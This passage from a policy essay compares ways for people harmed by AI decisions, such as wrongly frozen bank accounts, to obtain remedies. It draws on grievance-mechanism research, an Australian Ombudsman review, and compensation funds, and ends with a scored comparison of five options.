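| Legitimate | Customers trust the process, and the bank cannot interfere with its fairness |
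| Accessible | Customers know about it and get help with barriers such as language and cost |
| Predictable | The bank publishes the steps, the usual time for each and the possible outcomes |
| Equitable | A customer can get the information and advice she needs to argue on fair terms |
| Transparent | The bank tells her how her case is going and publishes enough to build confidence |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect internationally recognised human rights |
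| A source of continuous learning | The bank uses complaints to prevent future harm |
| Based on dialogue | The bank consults customers on the design and tries to reach agreement with them |

The criteria came from five pilot projects, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms* (2011). B-Tech's *Access to remedy and the technology sector* recommends them to technology companies and their regulators. Most of them describe how a process should run. Scheltema points out in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Remedy Outcomes of Non-Judicial Grievance Mechanisms* that their only requirement for results is compatibility with human rights. A bank could publish the steps of its complaints process and answer politely and on time, yet still reject nearly everyone who complains.

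Something similar has happened in the palm oil industry, where the main complaint scheme did well on the UN criteria but poorly on outcomes for complainants, according to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Non-State-Based Grievance Mechanisms in Providing Access to Remedy* (2021). Harrison and Wielga (2023), in *Grievance Mechanisms in Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, then compared it with five similar schemes. The other 20 schemes they found published nothing about the complaints they received.

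Three of the six schemes judge their own member companies, which produce palm oil, timber and sugar. Together, they produced one possible remedy. The palm oil scheme had handled almost 40 human rights cases in more than ten years. In four of the cases that complainants won, the company quit the scheme or sold the plantation to a non-member. The timber scheme expelled the company in all six cases that complainants won, but the complainants usually got nothing.

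The other three schemes rule on complaints against clothing factories that supply their members. They produced substantial benefits in 41%, 56% and 58% of the cases they ruled on. Harrison and Wielga attribute the difference to leverage, because a factory can't easily ignore the brands that buy its clothes. But six schemes are a small sample, and unpaid wages are easier to remedy than a lost forest, so leverage may not explain the whole gap.

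A bank has similar leverage over the company that sells it a fraud model. Its contract could require the developer to investigate and correct faults found through complaints. But Harrison and Wielga also warn that brands' demands for cheap clothes and quick delivery often cause abuses in the factories. Similarly, the model may flag so many honest customers because the bank insists on missing as little fraud as possible.

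### Notice and logs

A customer is more likely to question the right thing if the bank tells her that software froze her account. Dutch cities have tried to give such notice through public registers of their algorithms. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied one city's register, which listed 18 systems in use. They asked eight people from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices to map a tool that helps caseworkers decide who gets benefits. The participants found hazards the register alone would not have revealed, including that people might be unable to contest a wrong decision. Auditors in Rotterdam had already concluded that it was unclear who that city's register was for.

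A register of AI systems seems more useful to an ombudsman or a journalist than to someone whose benefits have stopped. That person needs a sentence in the decision letter saying that AI was involved. Such notices cost little, but people will stop reading them if every email from the bank carries one. A notice that explains exactly what triggered an account freeze could also help fraudsters avoid the next one.

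Logs let a reviewer check what happened. For each freeze, the bank would need to keep the payment data, the model version, the score, the threshold and what staff did next. If the developer updates the model in March and the customer complains in May, nobody can reproduce her score without the old version. Darapaneni and colleagues note that documentation is mostly voluntary outside the EU and that nobody enforces its completeness. In *The urban right to AI*, a thesis on city planning, Mushkani (2026) proposes that when public bodies buy a system, they secure the ability to audit it.

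One way to enforce record-keeping is to rule for the complainant when the log is missing. This works only if the ruling binds the organisation. Online platforms have lost thousands of cases this way without having to restore anything. Logs also expose innocent customers' finances to leaks and curious staff, so the bank should delete them once the deadline for complaints has passed.

### An independent reviewer who gives reasons

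A reviewer who works for the bank may hesitate to say that the bank's expensive new model is faulty. The prospect of outside review may also make internal reviewers more careful, which is one possible reason for Medicare Advantage insurers' high overturn rates. But independent review takes money and time, and an outsider knows less about the system. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite, a process in which people complain directly to the developer and a complaint oversight officer on its staff supervises. That would get facts to engineers faster, but the developer would be judging complaints against itself.

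Published reasons let other people use a ruling. They also help the complainant. Eder and colleagues observe that a well-reasoned decision may encourage her to go to court or save her from a hopeless case. Australia's experience suggests that organisations often give reasons too late. A fair number of people refused citizenship there appealed to a tribunal, heard a fuller explanation at an early meeting and withdrew. Many of them might never have appealed if the refusal letter had contained that explanation. Writing good reasons takes staff time, and a bank that freezes thousands of accounts would probably use standard paragraphs for most of them.

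### What four Australian agencies did with their tribunal cases

The Robodebt inquiry found that Australian officials had no system for learning from the tribunal rulings against them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (December 2024) examined whether four agencies now did better. The agencies deal with workers' compensation, immigration, disability support and social security, and accounted for about 96% of the cases people took to the tribunal. The Ombudsman's staff studied the agencies' documents and held 14 interviews, mainly with operational staff.

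All four agencies were willing to share lessons, but most had no agency-wide way of using tribunal outcomes to improve their decisions. Good practice often stayed in one team. For example, the immigration department's refugee division reported twice a year on why the tribunal had sent its decisions back, and recommended training and other changes. But the department had no overall strategy for its other branches.

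The agencies learned least from cases that settled. About 75% of workers' compensation cases, 74% of cases about disability support plans and up to 81% of second-stage social security appeals ended in a settlement. None of the four agencies made a point of analysing these cases, so they overlooked most of the evidence about what had gone wrong.

Recording the cause of each complaint matters because different causes call for different corrections. For example, the disability agency's annual figures showed that 98% of appeals ended without a tribunal decision. The agency explained that people often sent in new information after they appealed. The Ombudsman thought the reason might equally be that the first decisions were poor, that internal reviews were lax, or that the agency had not told people what evidence it needed. The 98% figure is consistent with all of these explanations.

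Staff could record a code for the cause when they close a case. For frozen accounts, the codes might include wrong data, missing context, an overly strict threshold and slow checking by staff. This takes perhaps a minute per case, but hurried employees will pick whichever code is at the top of the list, and a new kind of fault won't have a code. Someone should reread a random sample of files to catch both problems.

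The Ombudsman recommended quarterly reports to senior managers on trends in tribunal cases, including settlements, with measurable targets for improvement. The review is good evidence of what agencies neglect, but weaker evidence of how much they would gain by changing, because it did not test whether the agencies that learned more made fewer mistakes. The review also included no interviews with people who had appealed.

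### Reaching the people who did not complain

An organisation has a stronger financial reason to fix a fault if it must find and repay everyone the fault harmed. Suppose a bank's model wrongly freezes 1,000 accounts a year, each customer loses £100, and correcting the fault would cost £50,000 a year. If 100 customers complain and 80 win, the bank pays £8,000, so leaving the fault in place is cheaper. If the bank had to repay all 1,000, it would owe £100,000, and correcting the fault would be cheaper.

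The duty gives the bank more reason to fight the first complaint or settle it without saying why, because admitting the fault in that one case would now cost £100,000 instead of £100. The bank also has to work out which freezes were wrong, and may need to ask customers for evidence. A fixed payment to everyone in the affected group, like the Post Office's, would avoid much of that work.

A group complaint can address a fault that affects many people in a single case. In Harrison and Wielga's study, one clothing scheme received 2,034 complaints, many from single workers. Another received 66, mostly from unions or workers trying to form one, and these often concerned problems affecting hundreds or thousands of people. The second scheme received no complaints from China and few from Vietnam, where independent unions do not exist, so group complaints depend on having an organisation to bring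 them. Pi and colleagues found that public-interest groups sometimes act when the harm from an AI system is too diffuse for one person to prove.

British law gives approved consumer bodies a stronger version of this right. They can make a "super-complaint" about a feature of a financial market that harms consumers, and the FCA must publish a response within 90 days. An advice charity with fifty cases of frozen accounts could do this if it were approved. The savings club organisers would still need to find the charity, and its priorities might not match theirs.

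An office that can open its own investigations doesn't have to wait for anyone to organise. The Australian review, for example, found that all four agencies were neglecting their settlements, which a complaint about one settlement could never have shown. But such inquiries take staff away from individual cases and depend on honest answers, which the same office did not get when it asked about Robodebt.

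### Test cases

When many complaints depend on the same unclear rule, one carefully argued case can settle it for everyone. The Australian tax office has run a programme to fund such cases since the 1995–96 tax year. It pays a taxpayer's reasonable legal costs in a dispute with the office if the law is uncertain, the answer matters to a section of the public or an industry, and litigation is in the public interest. The office keeps a public register of the cases. The funding reduces the office's usual advantage as a frequent litigant, because the taxpayer can afford to argue the case properly.

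The four agencies in the Ombudsman's review told investigators that they rarely started test cases. When they lost a case they considered unimportant, they usually carried out the ruling without appealing, even if they thought it was wrong. In October 2024, a new tribunal replaced the old one. It has a panel that rules on significant issues, and most other members must take those rulings into account. The tribunal must also publish decisions that have significant legal conclusions or implications for government policy.

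Even a significant ruling may not be enough to make an agency correct its practice. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the social services department was recalculating a class of debts. In October the department said it would keep reviewing the debts according to its own reading of the law.

A test case would be well suited to deciding whether a bank may freeze a whole account because of the fraud model's score for one payment, since the answer is a rule. It would not help measure how often the model is wrong, which requires a sample of accounts. Test cases are also slow and expensive, and an organisation that chooses which ones to fund may avoid those it expects to lose.

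### The right to sue and the money to pay

When people can still go to court, they have a reason to refuse a poor offer, and the organisation has a reason to make a decent one. The EU's dispute bodies for online platforms preserve the right to go to court. But organisations that pay compensation want the person to give up their claim in return. If a customer could take £500 from a bank and then sue for more, the bank would offer less or fight from the start. A fair compromise is to let people give up their claim only after they have seen the relevant records and had some advice.

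The right to sue is worth little against a company that can't pay. A Guatemalan factory in Harrison and Wielga's study closed after reportedly paying its workers less than 10% of what it owed them. Gap and Hanesbrands, which had bought clothes from the factory, then contributed, and the workers reportedly received nearly 50%. An AI developer could also become insolvent, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Other developers could be beyond the legal reach of the people they harm. Pi and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that has not complied with European privacy fines and has no office or assets in the EU.

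*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) counted 53 cases in which AI companies compensated people, more than any other type of payer. Compensation therefore depends heavily on the company being solvent and willing to pay. A compensation fund instead collects the money in advance. In Britain, financial firms pay a levy that compensates customers when another firm collapses. The United States taxes vaccines to compensate people injured by them, and claimants don't have to prove the manufacturer was at fault.

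Some compensation funds pay people only if they give up their right to sue. The American government set up such a fund after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and about 97% of the families of those killed joined, agreeing not to sue the airlines. They were probably paid much sooner than they would have been through the courts, but they could no longer use a lawsuit to establish in public what the airlines had done wrong.

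A fund for AI harms would have the same problem. It could pay the savings club organiser her lost rent without anyone finding out why the model flagged her. If every developer pays the same levy, careful companies subsidise careless ones. A levy that rises with the number of valid claims would give developers a reason to correct faults, but also a reason to dispute claims.

### Conflicts between good features

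Publication can endanger the people it is meant to help. Two of the clothing schemes kept workers' names secret because the workers feared reprisals, so Harrison and Wielga could not ask them whether they had received what the schemes reported. For frozen accounts, an ombudsman could publish the cause and the remedy without the customer's name. But if only one savings club in a small town had been in trouble, her neighbours would still recognise her.

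An easy form brings in more people, but also more complaints outside the office's remit. The clothing scheme in Bangladesh gave out its phone number at meetings for all workers. More than half of the 2,034 complaints it received were outside its scope, partly because it covered only health and safety. The sugar scheme had received one complaint in almost a decade. Sorting out irrelevant complaints is a nuisance, but it is better than hearing from nobody, and a clear opening question would catch many of the irrelevant ones.

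Organizations often put speed ahead of inquiry because speed is easier to measure. The Australian workers' compensation agency set targets for finishing cases and cut its open tribunal cases from 805 to 397 in three and a half years. That surely helped many injured workers. But the agency did not study its settlements to find out what had caused the disputes, and the Ombudsman warned that staff may manipulate whatever figure managers target. A bank can avoid part of this conflict by releasing a customer's money today and having someone else investigate the model next week.

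Settling complaints case by case may be unfair to people who don't appeal. Disability support depends on individual needs, so the Australian agency had good reason to settle each case on its facts. But so many cases settled that some people came to believe they could get certain kinds of support, such as specialist housing, only by appealing. If that was true, people with the same needs received different support depending on whether they had the energy to appeal. Publishing the usual outcome for common situations would reduce this inequality while leaving room for exceptions.

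### Five options compared

The table scores five options from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). The scores are judgements about typical schemes, not measurements. They are based on an AI ombudsman that can demand records and open investigations but only recommend remedies, and a certified outside body like those that review platforms' decisions in the EU.

| Option | Access | Independence | Binding force | Publicity | Power to correct the system | Total |
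|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeal | 3: free, quick and close at hand | 0: the organisation judges itself | 2: it can carry out its own decision at once, but need not decide fairly | 0: results stay private | 2: the deployer controls the threshold, but seldom the model | 7 |
| AI ombudsman | 2: free, but people must know that AI was involved | 3: a separate public office | 1: recommendations work only if the organisation cares about criticism | 3: it can publish cases and investigations | 2: it can find a pattern, but not order a change | 11 |
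| Certified outside body | 2: free or cheap, but many cases are inadmissible | 2: separate, but it depends on fees for each case | 0: the platform can refuse | 2: some publish anonymised cases and statistics | 1: it can only pass patterns on | 7 |
| Complaint to a regulator | 2: free, but the regulator may not investigate | 3: a public authority | 2: it can bind the company, but seldom awards the complainant money | 2: it publishes major decisions, but few complaints | 3: it can order changes or stop a system's use | 12 |
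| Compensation fund | 2: no need to prove fault, but people must find it and qualify | 2: separate, but its funders may press for low awards | 3: it pays without the company's consent | 1: it publishes totals, but seldom causes | 1: only a levy linked to claims encourages correction | 9 |

The totals weight all five qualities equally, but a customer with rent due tomorrow would care about some more than others. The one-point gap between the regulator and the ombudsman means little.

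Suppose the savings club organiser goes to the AI ombudsman. An investigator asks the bank for her log and for the causes it recorded for other freezes, and finds forty more savings clubs among them. He gets the developer to run the model, which flags 300 of a thousand made-up clubs. The ombudsman recommends compensation for all the organisers and a rule that staff check such payments before freezing an account. The report names the bank and the developer, so other banks with the same model can test it. But the bank may reply that the extra checks would let too much fraud through, and the ombudsman can't make it change anything.

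If she goes to the financial regulator instead, it may not act on her complaint, because one frozen account is weak evidence of a systemic failure. Fifty cases from an advice charity would be harder to ignore. The regulator could then order the bank to review two years of freezes, repay the customers it had wronged and test a new threshold before using it. If the regulator has no authority over the model's developer, the bank would have to use its contract with the developer to get the model changed.

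The two work best in sequence. The ombudsman finds the forty clubs and sends the evidence to the regulator, which must decide by a fixed date whether to act, and must publish its reasons. This process could easily take a year, so the bank would still need an internal appeal that can release the customer's money on the day her rent is due.
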